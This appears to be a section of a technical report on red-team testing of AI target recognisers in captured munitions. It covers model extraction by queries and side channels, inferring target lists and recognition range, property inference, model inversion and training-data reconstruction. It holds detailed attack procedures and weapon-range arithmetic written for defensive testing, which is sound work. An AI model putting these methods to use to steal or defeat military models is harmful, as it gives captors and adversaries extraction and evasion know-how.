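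Encrypting the stored model does not remove this leakage. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists successful attacks on microcontrollers, reprogrammable chips, Jetson modules and an encrypted accelerator design from AMD-Xilinx. It also explains why most defences do not suit commercial accelerators. Shuffling the order of calculations is designed for chips that perform them one after another, and masking, which mixes random numbers into the arithmetic, generally requires custom hardware.

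Their own defence works on an unmodified Google Edge TPU, a commercial AI accelerator. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks among them at random for every image. In its strongest setting, the defence kept the t-score below 4.5 for most of the network and changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. Three versions of the example recogniser would take about 30 MB, and a captor who could read the file would get all three.

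### Training a substitute on the munition's answers

Copying by queries needs no probe. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. The attacker collects a small starting set of images.
2. The attacker queries the target with each image and records the label.
3. The attacker trains a new network, the substitute, on the images and these labels.
4. The attacker uses the substitute to generate new images, often ones close to the point where its answer changes.
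5. The attacker queries the target with the new images, adds them to the set and repeats the process until the query budget runs out.

The starting images need not come from the owner. *DeepTracer* (2025) divides published attacks into those that begin with a few of the owner's training images, those that use public images and those that generate artificial images. Captors of an infrared munition could also photograph their own vehicles with a thermal camera.

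Monitoring queries doesn't help once the owner has lost the device. *FlowGuard* (2026) also describes defences that slightly falsify the probabilities to mislead the substitute model's training. These don't prevent copying by an attacker who uses only the labels, and a weapon can't give a false label without attacking the wrong thing.

Success is measured by fidelity, or how often a substitute agrees with the original, but one high score can be misleading. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, built many substitutes for the same target, using tabular data, medical images and text. Substitutes with similar fidelity differed considerably in other respects, including how fairly they treated different groups of people. Two substitutes for a munition's model could likewise agree with the original equally often but disagree about which camouflage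 works, so testers should train several and try the resulting decoys on the original.

### Calculating the weights from the answers

A network built from ReLU operations can also leak its weights through its outputs. For example, the output of a neuron that computes max(0, 2x − 6) stays at zero until x reaches 3, then rises by 2 for every unit of x. Anyone who can see the output can read the weight from the slope and work out the constant from the slope and the position of the bend. A full network has many such bends, and the attacker uses them to work out the neurons layer by layer.

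If the device returns only a label, the attacker can't measure the slope of the output, so they follow the boundary between two labels. The boundary is straight until a neuron switches on or off, where it changes direction. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that this attack gets exponentially harder with depth. Some neurons are on for almost every input, and even one of them can block the attack unless the attacker recovers its weights. Their partial solution is to infer those weights from the behaviour of the next layer.

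In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, later copied trained networks using only their output labels, to their knowledge the first time anyone had done so. Each network had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. This result does not show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real images.

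A network of that size has about 14,000 weights if it takes a full 28 by 28 pixel image, roughly one seven-hundredth of the example recogniser. The attack also assumes that the attacker:

- knows the architecture
- can submit any numbers as inputs, not just valid pixel values
- faces a network that calculates with high precision
- faces a network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

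An 8-bit image recogniser normally does not meet the last two conditions. Its outputs change in steps, which hide the exact position of a bend, and most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small group of weights across the whole image.

These limits may not last. *Normal Alignment* (2026) presents another improvement to one of the hardest steps, working out whether a neuron's weights are positive or negative. Qaiss and colleagues also cite a 2026 attack that uses electromagnetic measurements to see which neurons are on, which extends the method to networks that are not fully connected. A captor can query the model and take these measurements at the same time.

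### What each answer is worth

The number of images a captor needs depends partly on how much information the munition reveals per image. The example recogniser's weights take up 80 million bits. The table shows the fewest images that could determine all of those bits, assuming that none are redundant and that the captor tests 20 images a second without a break.

| What the captor sees | Most information per image | Fewest images | Time |
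|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the munition attacks | 1 bit | 80 million | 46 days |
| One of twelve classes, or no report | 3.7 bits | 21.6 million | 12.5 days |
| Twelve 8-bit raw scores | 96 bits | 830,000 | Half a day |

No known attack is nearly this efficient on a network of this size, and trained weights contain redundancy, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, they show that a limit on the number of queries can't protect a weapon that a captor holds for two years. A useful substitute needs far fewer answers. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues described earlier, 1,000 answers and the right public architecture were enough to design image changes that halved a classifier's accuracy.

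Even if a munition outputs only yes or no, a captor can gradually change a vehicle's heat pattern until the munition stops reporting it, which marks the point where the probability falls below the 0.80 reporting threshold. The test plan should therefore record what a sealed unit outputs, including any scores that appear on a maintenance connector or in a log, and whether testers supply images digitally or through the camera.

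### When to pay for these tests

Substitute training is worth including in almost every plan. The owner has the model, so testers can run the experiment on an ordinary computer and hide everything except the answers a captor would see. They can judge the substitute's fidelity against the same baseline as an extracted copy.

Physical tests should wait until the storage and memory checks have passed, and they are worth doing only if the secret would stay in use longer than the tests take. Months of laboratory work might be justified for weights that stay in service for years, but rarely for a threshold that changes every quarter.

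When both conditions hold, a leakage assessment on the production chip is a sensible first step. If it finds a leak, testers can try to recover the first layer's weights while the chip runs the real model on real infrared images, since Qaiss and colleagues found that random weights and random inputs both give misleading results. Testers can then attack a deep layer, starting with the correct weights for all the earlier ones. If the attack fails even with that help, a captor using the same method would fail too. If it succeeds, the result is less conclusive, because a captor's mistakes in early layers could still spoil the recovery of later ones.

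Trying to extract the whole network is a research project. For a deep recogniser, it would probably be an expensive failure that proves little about next year's methods. It makes more sense for a shallow network, or for a public model adapted with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, because the captor then has far fewer weights to recover. The 223,000-weight Thales network described earlier is smaller than the 8-layer network that was extracted using 5,000 noise-free traces, so a model of that kind deserves a closer look.

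Mathematical extraction is worth testing on any small, fully connected network that calculates in high precision, such as one that helps to steer the munition, but not yet on an 8-bit convolutional recogniser. The owner can review the literature once a year and commission a test of the recogniser when someone extracts a trained, low-precision convolutional network.

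## Working out the target list and sensor from a recovered model

Suppose every protection has failed and a captor holds the example recogniser's weights and the code that prepares images for them. The captor wants to know which vehicles the munition attacks, how far away it can recognise them and where its owner collected the training images. Testers playing the captor should get the same files and a complete unit, but none of the developer's documentation. They should also write down their best guess at the target list before opening any file. Officers who have fought the owner for a year could probably name most of the twelve vehicles without the model, so the test should measure only what the model adds to the testers' guess.

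### What the files contain

An analyst can read the number of classes from the model's final layer. The class names are nearly as certain if the code lists them, as it did in the Russian modules that Tom's Hardware describes, but a careful developer replaces the names with codes such as C01 to C12.

The code may also show the owner's priorities. A ranking that decides between two vehicles in view is strong evidence of them, while separate thresholds for each class are weaker evidence. Suppose a later version of the recogniser reports a missile launcher at a probability of 0.60 but a truck only at 0.90. The owner may value launchers so highly that it accepts more false alarms to hit them, or the developer may have lowered the threshold because the network recognises launchers poorly. Testers can check by running the recogniser on genuine images of both vehicles. The low threshold probably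 reflects priority if launchers usually score 0.95, and poor recognition if they usually score 0.65.

Each output also has a constant that the network adds to its score, and the constant tends to be larger for classes that were common in training. In the simplest case, a class with ten times as many images as another has a constant larger by ln 10, or about 2.3. Many developers balance their classes to avoid this, so the constants are only a hint of how common each class was.

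The input layer gives the patch dimensions and the number of channels. One channel means a grey image, such as infrared or radar. Three channels are ambiguous because developers often copy a grey image into all three when they adapt a colour model.

The constants used to scale pixels can indicate the camera's bit depth. If the code subtracts 7,900 from each pixel and divides by 350, the raw values must go far above 255, the maximum for an 8-bit camera. A 14-bit camera, whose values run to 16,383, is a likely source. Software commonly hides this clue by stretching every patch to the same brightness range or by keeping the public base model's constants, which describe ordinary photographs.

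A captor cannot tell the camera's waveband from any of these numbers. Thermal cameras usually work in mid-wave infrared (about 3 to 5 micrometres) or long-wave infrared (about 8 to 14 micrometres). A captor who has the camera can identify the waveband by examining the lens and detector. A captor who got the weights from a simulator would have to compare the network's scores on mid-wave and long-wave images of the same vehicles.

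Weights can also reveal statistics of the training images. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the large language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Two of the classifiers had been trained on grey images of Japanese characters, and for these Claude correctly ruled out colour photographs, although the prompt described the input as colour. It reasoned that identical channels receive identical adjustments in training, so their weights can't drift apart. The check is unreliable on its own, because two networks trained on colour photographs of food also passed as grey.

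Claude did much worse at naming classes. It mistook a satellite land-cover classifier, which was 99.57 percent accurate, for a classifier of animal photographs, with 70 percent confidence, and read the output for trees as "frog". When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network that classified vehicles and animals, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it misidentified all nine of the class pairs it interpreted. Most of these results come from single runs, and a state laboratory would use tools. The results suggest that testers can tell from the weights which coded classes resemble each other, but need images to name them.

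### Naming coded classes

Testers work out which vehicle class C07 represents by showing the recogniser images of candidate vehicles and noting which class scores highest. A top score for C07 is weak evidence by itself, because a vehicle outside the target list can also score highly, as the withheld vehicle did in the nine-class export version.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured a similar effect in radar classifiers of 40 civilian vehicles. Ten of the vehicles had training images only from an angle 45 degrees away from the test angle, while the other thirty had training images from both angles. The classifiers labeled 89.5 percent of the ten vehicles' test images as one of the thirty. Testers should therefore accept a name only if the candidate wins across many angles and distances and its lookalikes do not.

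A captor could also try to predict the classes from the weights. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, fine-tuned four public models into 4,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random 50 of 100 classes. They then trained another network to predict, from a single layer's weights, which classes a classifier had learned. It was right for 71 to 89 percent of classes, depending on the public model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The approach depended on the classifiers sharing the same starting weights. In a smaller experiment, a simple version reached 84 percent when they did and 50 percent when each started from its own.

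The example recogniser started from a public base model, so a captor could fine-tune hundreds of models from that base on different sets of vehicles and use them as training examples. This requires infrared images of every candidate vehicle, and a captor who has those can simply run them through the recogniser. The method might still help a captor who has recovered only part of the network, if the recovered layer is informative.

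### Size, viewing angle and contrast

Testers next measure when recognition fails. They vary each vehicle's size in pixels, its viewing angle and its contrast with the background, and record how often the recogniser reports the correct class. Eight sizes, twelve angles and five contrasts for each of twelve classes make 5,760 combinations. With ten images per combination, a device that processes 20 images a second finishes in 48 minutes.

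The grid should include very small and faint vehicles. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers defines a small target as one that typically covers less than 9 by 9 pixels. Researchers call a target dim when its signal-to-clutter ratio is below 3. They commonly calculate this ratio as the difference in brightness between target and background, divided by the variation in the background, but definitions differ, so the test report should give the formula.

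Contrast also depends on the time of day. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) tested detectors on drone footage of a Virginia highway at noon and just after sunset. The thermal models did poorly at noon, probably because the camera's resolution was low and the warm asphalt blended with the cars, an effect called thermal crossover. A captor who can find the contrast at which the recogniser fails can estimate the hours when it will miss vehicles on a road.

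The model's errors are informative too. In the Virginia tests, one model briefly labelled cars as trucks as they entered the frame, so testers should include vehicles only partly in view. They should also record which decoys the recogniser accepts, and blank out parts of genuine images to see which parts affect the score. Some of the images should come from the captured camera. *Filter design for small target detection on infrared imagery using normalized-cross-correlation layer* (2020) notes that faulty detector pixels remain after even the best correction and often look like small targets.

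### From pixels to metres

Suppose the trials show that the recogniser needs a vehicle to be 16 pixels long. To turn this into a distance, testers need to know how much of the scene each pixel covers. If the camera is 640 pixels wide and sees a 12-degree field, the angle per pixel is

θ = 12° / 640 = 0.209 radians / 640 ≈ 0.33 milliradians

A vehicle of length L spans n pixels at a distance R = L / (n × θ). For a 7-metre vehicle seen from the side,

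R = 7 / (16 × 0.000327) ≈ 1,340 metres

At 30 metres a second, that leaves the vehicle's crew about 45 seconds between first recognition and impact. The inputs come from different places:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels needed | 16 | Trials with the recovered model |
| Image width | 640 pixels | Captured detector, or the frame size in the code |
| Field of view | 12 degrees | Captured lens and detector |
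| Vehicle length | 7 metres | Reference books, once testers have named the class |

Someone with only the weights can work out the 16-pixel minimum but not the 1,340-metre range, because the range also depends on the lens. With a 6-degree lens, the same network would reach about 2,670 metres. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6 percent accuracy for a thermal recogniser at distances up to 5,000 metres. A 7-metre vehicle at that distance would be only about four pixels long in the example camera, so the result probably depends heavily on the optics and can't serve as an estimate for another weapon. The study also did not analyse how accuracy varies with the false-alarm rate.

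Resizing is easy to overlook. If the software enlarges a 64-pixel crop to 128 pixels, a vehicle that spans 16 pixels at the network's input spans only 8 on the detector, and the range doubles. Range also depends on viewing angle. The same vehicle may be 3.5 metres wide from the front, which halves the range if the network still needs 16 pixels.

Testers must also state how often recognition succeeds at 16 pixels. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) describes a standard curve for thermal imagers:

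P = (N/N₅₀)ᴱ / (1 + (N/N₅₀)ᴱ), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N₅₀)

N is the number of cycles, or pairs of light and dark bars, that the imager can resolve across the target, and N₅₀ is the number that gives a 50 percent chance of recognition. A cycle takes at least two pixels, so 16 pixels can resolve at most 8 cycles. If N₅₀ is 8 cycles, the recogniser succeeds 94 percent of the time at 670 metres, 50 percent at 1,340 metres and 11 percent at 2,670 metres. If 16 pixels instead gave a 90 percent chance of recognition, the 50 percent range would be about 2,300 metres. Engineers developed this curve for people looking at a display, so testers should measure the recogniser's own curve and use the formula only as a rough check.

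Air reduces thermal contrast with distance. The 2019 model multiplies the temperature difference between a target and its background by exp(−a × R), where a is the attenuation per kilometre and R is the range in kilometres. At 1,340 metres, a vehicle 4 degrees warmer than its background appears 3.1 degrees warmer if a is 0.2, but only about 1 degree warmer if humid air raises a to 1. The weather can't be determined from the weights or the optics, so a range estimate should always state the weather conditions it assumes.

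### Traces of where the training images came from

A network can learn from anything that separates its classes, including the ground around a vehicle. The best evidence for this comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes recorded along a flight path. The most common test set for this kind of radar is MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released it in the late 1990s.

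Shaya blanked out the vehicles in the MSTAR images and trained networks on the remaining frame of background, 16 pixels wide. The networks still classified the vehicles correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Schumacher and colleagues had already warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods exploited MSTAR's background. Shaya's newer finding concerns ATRNet-STAR, a much larger dataset with 40 civilian vehicles in five scenes. The table gives the percent accuracy of separate networks trained on each type of image.

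| What the network was shown | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that networks trained on the vehicle alone are significantly better than those trained on the whole image. Shaya found no such gain on MSTAR, where the training and test images share a background, but found a gain of 8 points on new scenes, where they don't. This difference in backgrounds helps to explain the apparent conflict between the two results.

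These experiments prove that the background identifies the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that eight networks trained on whole MSTAR images used it. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background, and calculated each region's Shapley value, its average effect on the correct class's score over every combination of the other regions. The background accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total. In the two networks closest in size to the example recogniser, with 6.5 and 16.8 million weights, it accounted for 33 and 34 percent.

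Li, Yang and colleagues trace part of the effect to the ratio between vehicle and background brightness, which differs between classes in a pattern shared by the training and test images. The scenes were all flat grassland, but the researchers note that the height, sparseness and water content of vegetation can change its radar reflection. The details of the MSTAR collection that might fully explain the pattern are not public.

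A captor could use this effect to look for where the training images were taken. Whole-image accuracy in Shaya's scene test was 96.8 percent on scenes from training and 22.8 percent on new ones, partly because the training scenes were simple and the new ones cluttered. If a captor photographed the same vehicles in several candidate places and the recogniser did far better in one, the training images might have come from there or from somewhere similar. Neither Shaya nor Li, Yang and colleagues tried this.

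The viewing angles in the training images are easier to infer. Shaya trained networks on images from a single angle above the horizon. A network trained at 30 degrees was right 88 percent of the time at that angle, 71 percent at 45 degrees, 59 percent at 15 degrees and 30 percent at 60 degrees. A captor who tested it at all four angles could correctly guess that it was trained at 30 degrees. For a diving munition, the best angle may simply match its flight path. A difference between classes is more revealing. If the example recogniser identified nine vehicles from every direction and three only from steep angles, the captor could suspect that the owner had photographed those three from the air.

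There is less evidence on infrared. *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery by Data Efficient Training* (2022) describes background bias as a problem in classifying simulated images of armoured personnel carriers, tanks and trucks. The camera can also bias a classifier. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) found that networks meant to identify an object's manufacturer could instead recognise which camera had taken the picture. If all the images of the three withheld vehicles came from one unusual sensor, the recogniser could have learned to associate that sensor's image texture with those vehicles.

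### Property inference

Property inference, also called distribution inference, replaces such clues with a statistical test. The attacker starts with a specific question, such as whether half of a class's images or only a fifth show snow, and then takes these steps:

1. The attacker trains several local models on data in which half of the images show snow, and several on data in which a fifth do.
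2. The attacker runs the same images through the local models and the captured one.
3. The attacker works out which group of local models gives answers closer to the captured model's.

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D = Σ N_c × ln(N_c / M_c)

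N_c is the probability a local model assigns to class c, and M_c is the probability the captured model assigns to it. Suppose the captured model gives an image 0.70 for a tank and 0.30 for a truck. A local model trained on snow-heavy data gives 0.80 and 0.20, a divergence of 0.026 from the captured model. One trained on snow-poor data gives 0.50 and 0.50, a divergence of 0.087. The snow-heavy model is closer, so this image is evidence that the captured model was also trained on snow-heavy data. The attack averages the divergence over many images and compares every pair of local models.

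In eleven tests on personal records, face photographs and X-rays, the team tried to tell whether half or a fifth of a model's training examples had a given attribute. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and the attack exceeded 78 percent in ten of the tests. It used only the models' output probabilities, yet it beat the best attack that read the weights in nine of the eleven tests. It did worst on wavy hair, with 57 percent accuracy against 92 percent for the weights-based attack, so testers should run both.

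Models usually leak little of this information. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) estimated the leak as equivalent to fewer than three training examples in nine of its eleven tests. That is enough to tell whether half or a fifth of the training data has some property, but probably not whether the share is 50 or 45 percent. The paper's attack also requires suitable data for each candidate answer, so a captor with no infrared images of the vehicles in snow could not run it. The owner's testers have such images and should run the attack once with the real training data, as a worst case, and once with images that a captor could plausibly collect.

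*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses little privacy risk because it reveals facts about a whole dataset and hardly anything about particular people. That argument applies poorly to a weapon, where facts about the whole dataset, such as the season or region it was collected in, may be secret. The paper also cites doubts about whether an older version of the attack works on deep networks. Suri and colleagues' results partly answer those doubts, though none of their tests used infrared images of vehicles.

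The owner can act on a positive result. Suri and colleagues found that adding noise during training gave little protection. Re-sampling the data, for instance to even out the seasons, worked in most cases where the owner knew which property to hide.

A negative result applies only to the question the testers asked. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the same point about its own failed attacks, which covered particular datasets, properties and sample sizes. Testers should therefore report "no sign of a seasonal imbalance with 20 local models and 2,000 test images" rather than "the model does not reveal the season".

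### What the model can't settle

A vehicle missing from the target list may still have been in the training data. The developer may have used it as an example of what to ignore, placed it under a broader label such as "truck", or deleted the model's output for it before export.

An analyst also can't judge the quality of the intelligence behind a class from its name. The owner could have trained that class on a spy's photographs, pictures from an arms fair or computer simulations. High accuracy doesn't prove that the intelligence was good, since MSTAR networks reached 73 percent with no vehicle in view. Low accuracy could come from poor images or from a vehicle that is hard to tell from similar ones. Even a good guess at where the images came from would not reveal who took them.

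### The test record

Testers should give every inference a confidence level before the owner reveals the correct answers. "Certain" means they read it directly from the files or hardware. "High" means repeated trials agree and the testers have ruled out the obvious alternatives. "Moderate" means one plausible alternative remains, and "low" means the evidence only suggests the answer. The entries below are examples.

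| Inference | Evidence | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser has twelve classes | Outputs in the final layer | Weights | Certain |
| C07 is a particular armoured vehicle | It wins from every angle, and its lookalikes don't | Weights and the testers' images | High |
| Launchers have priority over trucks | Lower threshold, although launchers score well in trials | Code and trials | High |
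| The camera is 14-bit | Pixel scaling | Code | Moderate; certain once testers examine the detector |
| It recognises a 7-metre vehicle side-on half the time at 1,340 metres in clear air | 16-pixel limit and 12-degree lens | Weights, optics and reference books | High |
| The owner photographed three vehicles only from above | Those three fail at shallow angles | Trials | Moderate |
| Half of C04's images show snow | Property inference test | Model outputs and the testers' images | Low |
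| Who supplied the images of C11 | None | None | No conclusion |

The owner then marks each answer right or wrong. If answers the testers rated "high" confidence are wrong as often as those they rated "low", the testers' confidence does not indicate how confident a real captor would be.

The score for the target list needs to be compared with what testers could guess without the model. Testers who picked 12 vehicles at random from 40 candidates would get 3.6 right on average (12 × 12 / 40), and experienced officers would do much better. If the testers' initial guess had eight correct names and their final list has all twelve, they learned four names from the model. If three of those are the vehicles that appear only in classified images, replacing the class names with codes did not protect the most important part of the list.

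## Testing whether training data can be reconstructed

An attack on a recovered model can produce an image typical of a class (model inversion) or a particular training photograph (reconstruction). The two can look alike, and testers who confuse them may report a false leak or dismiss a real one.

### Model inversion

To invert the recogniser, an attacker starts with a random image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the score of one class. The search looks for the image x that maximises

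ln p_k(x) + λ × R(x)

p_k(x) is the probability that the network gives class k, R(x) is higher for more realistic images, and λ sets how much realism counts. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, note that a search without any such term usually ends in noise, because a network can be very confident about patterns that no camera would record. The invented figures below show how the choice of λ changes the winner.

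| Candidate image | Probability of C11 | R | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.999 | −40 | **−0.001** | −4.0 | −40.0 |
| Blurred vehicle shape | 0.95 | −6 | −0.05 | **−0.65** | −6.1 |
| Sharp picture of a different truck | 0.40 | −1 | −0.92 | −1.02 | **−1.9** |

R can simply reward smoothness. Stronger attacks use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker adjusts these numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate image looks like a photograph. A captor could train such a model on public infrared images of vehicles.

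Model inversion with a generator produces sharper images, but the generator supplies much of the detail. If the recogniser responds to a hot patch at the rear of a vehicle, the generator fills in wheels, hull and terrain based on the public vehicles it has learned from. An analyst can't tell which parts came from the recogniser, so a sharp inverted image is weak evidence of a classified signature.

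The owner's testers can train the generator on the secret images, which removes the captor's main handicap. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) tests three published inversion attacks with this advantage to show their limits even under ideal conditions. But a generator trained this way may reproduce the secret images without any information from the recogniser, so testers also need to run it with a recogniser that was not trained on them.

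The average image of a class can itself be sensitive. According to Haim and colleagues, inversion tends to give blurry results because the members of a class don't all look alike. The classes a weapon is trained to recognize can be more uniform. If the developer has only a few dozen images of a foreign vehicle, all taken from above with the engine running, their average may be close to the vehicle's real heat pattern. Camouflage designers could use that average even if no single photograph had leaked. It will still be incomplete, because the network needs only the features that separate this vehicle from the other eleven. An exhaust that all twelve have in the same place may not appear.

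Testers can measure how much a recogniser's weights disclose about a vehicle by asking analysts who have never seen it to mark its hot areas on an image reconstructed from the model. The analysts then do the same with an image from a control recogniser trained without the classified pictures. If they find four of five hot areas with the real model and two with the control, the weights probably disclosed two.

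### Recovering images from the weights

Haim and colleagues were the first, to their knowledge, to recover a large share of a classifier's actual training images from its weights alone. Their method relies on a mathematical result about networks that training has pushed until they classify every training image correctly. For certain simple designs with two classes, the final weights approximately satisfy

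θ = a₁y₁g(x₁) + a₂y₂g(x₂) + … + aₙyₙg(xₙ)

θ is the list of all the weights, up to an overall scale. For each training image xᵢ, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and g(xᵢ) lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. The number aᵢ measures the image's influence. An attacker who holds θ can calculate g for any picture, so they search for a set of pictures and influences that makes the two sides match.

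The method cannot recover images far from the boundary between the classes, because their influence on the trained weights is zero. Haim and colleagues compared the method with inversion on 20 training points in a plane. Inversion found seven of them, and the new method found all 20.

They then trained a three-layer network on 500 small colour photographs, labelled as vehicles or animals. They ran the search 100 times and compared the resulting 100,000 candidates with the training set. The 45 best matches they display, equal to 9 percent of the set, closely resemble real training images apart from some noise. A similar network trained on 500 handwritten digits gave comparable results.

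Haim and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that favoured it. They trained for a million passes over the data and started the first layer from unusually small weights. Reconstructions were worse with ordinary starting weights or shorter training. Convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition, were harder to attack, and the researchers left them for later work.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) moved it closer to ordinary practice in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. They took large public image models, left the weights unchanged, and trained small classifiers on the 768 numbers that each model computes for a picture. With 100 training photographs of food or wildlife, most of the classifiers were more than 95 percent accurate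 on new pictures. The attack recovered the sets of 768 numbers and then searched for images that would produce them.

Many of the reconstructed pictures, at 224 by 224 pixels, resembled particular training photographs. Oz and colleagues also found that the classifiers became vulnerable well before their accuracy stopped improving, so a developer can't rely on stopping training early for protection. The attack did worse on linear classifiers, which have few weights, and on public convolutional models. Oz and colleagues did not test it on models that were fine-tuned in full, as the example recogniser was.

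*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights of some two-layer networks exactly determine the training images near the decision boundary. The proof covers networks whose neurons raise their input to the third or a higher power. If the neurons only square it, many different training sets would give the same weights. With cubing neurons and 28 by 28 pixel images, the proof requires at least 307,720 neurons, far more than the 1,000 per layer in the paper's experiments.

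Their practical contribution is a step that splits a stuck candidate into two slightly different ones and continues the search from both. In a test with 100 training images, this step improved 21 of the 25 best reconstructions on each of two datasets. It did little for colour photographs that the older method had recovered badly.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reconstruct training data from the change in a model's weights during training, so the attacker needs the starting weights as well as the final ones. A captor rarely has the starting weights of a model trained from scratch, but the example recogniser started from a public model. In a test with 100 training images, reconstruction errors shrank as the network became wider.

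### Why more training images make recovery harder

Oz and colleagues compare the attack to solving a system of equations. Each weight supplies one equation, and the unknowns are the values in every training image plus one influence per image:

equations per unknown = number of weights / (number of images × (values per image + 1))

If the value is below 1, the equations can't determine all the images, though they may still determine some. The table applies the formula to the published experiments and to the example recogniser, assuming grey patches of 128 by 128 pixels.

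| Model | Weights | Training images | Equations per unknown | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues, three layers, colour photographs | 4.1 million | 500 | 2.7 | Dozens of images |
| Oz and colleagues, small classifier on a public model | 385,000 | 100 | 5.0 | Many recognisable images |
| Shen and colleagues, three layers, colour photographs | 4.1 million | 100 | 13 | Better versions of most of the images already recovered well |
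| Example recogniser, all images | 10 million | 40,000 | 0.015 | Not tested |
| Example recogniser, if only 600 images have any influence | 10 million | 600 | 1.0 | Not tested |

The fourth row suggests that nobody will recover the example recogniser's whole training set this way. The fifth row is a reason for caution, because a few hundred images near the class boundaries could account for most of the influence. Some of those images could be classified material, especially if the rarest vehicles are also the hardest to tell apart.

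Counting pixels may also overstate the difficulty of recovery. Tansley and colleagues prove, for a simple type of network, that recovery becomes easier when the images vary in only a few ways. Thermal patches of a vehicle against smooth ground may be such a case. But rounding the weights to 8 bits makes every equation less exact. There is little evidence either way from larger datasets. Oz and colleagues tested up to 2,000 images, and *ImpMIA* (2025) puts the limit of existing attacks at a few thousand, mostly on simple fully connected networks.

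### Convincing pictures that were never in the training set

A solution to the equations need not be the real training set. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many other datasets fit the weights equally well, so an attacker who knows nothing about the data cannot tell which is real. For example, one can merge two images into an intermediate one, or split one image into two, and the set will still fit. In an experiment with 500 artificial data points, every run ended with nearly the same error, between 330 and 332, but some runs ended much further from the true data than others. With photographs, the outputs looked like averages of several training images.

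*Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) found the same ambiguity by experiment. When the search started from realistic pictures outside the training set, it quickly settled on solutions that did not resemble the training data. A captor who starts with photographs of likely vehicles could therefore end up with a convincing picture of an event that never happened.

Based on this result, Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret constant to every training pixel as a defence, so that the attacker searches in the wrong range. This would not protect a munition, because the weapon must add the same constant to each camera image, and a captor who reads its preprocessing code will find the constant.

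The studies also disagree about the effect of longer training. Haim and colleagues and Oz and colleagues found that it made reconstruction easier, while Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes networks less vulnerable. They probably differ because the conclusion of Refael and colleagues applies to an attacker who does not know the data's range. Testers of a weapon should assume that the captor knows it.

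Even a successful search leaves the captor with thousands of candidates to sort. Shen and colleagues found that as their search went on, the error kept falling while the pictures became less like the real images, so the error is a poor guide to when to stop. Oz and colleagues partly solved the sorting problem. Because good reconstructions tend to cluster, they grouped 25,000 candidates by similarity and turned only the 45 largest groups into pictures. This selection needed no training images, and many of the pictures resembled real ones.

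### Models that generate, and images hidden on purpose

A generative model can output copies of its training data, which a recogniser with twelve outputs can't do. Haim and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted sensitive passages from language models by having them complete sentences, and Refael and colleagues cite similar results for image generators. The attacker generates many outputs and then has to decide which are copies of training data. According to Wang and Luan, a 2021 study showed that this reduces extraction to membership inference.

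Testing every possible record to see whether it was in the training data works only when there are few possible records. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* accepts the approach for tables but calls it unreasonable for images. A table with four columns, each with ten possible values, has 10,000 possible rows, while the number of possible 128 by 128 pixel patches has more than 39,000 digits.

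A weapons developer short of infrared pictures might fine-tune an image generator on the 6,000 classified images and use it to make thousands of synthetic ones, even if the munition itself carries no generator. If the generator copies a real image, the copy could enter a supposedly unclassified dataset and then an export model. Testers should check synthetic images against the classified originals before anyone reuses them. They should check generated text with the same care. A long exact match with a secret report is strong evidence of copying, but a stock military phrase is not. Recovering text used for fine-tuning also raises questions about the base model.

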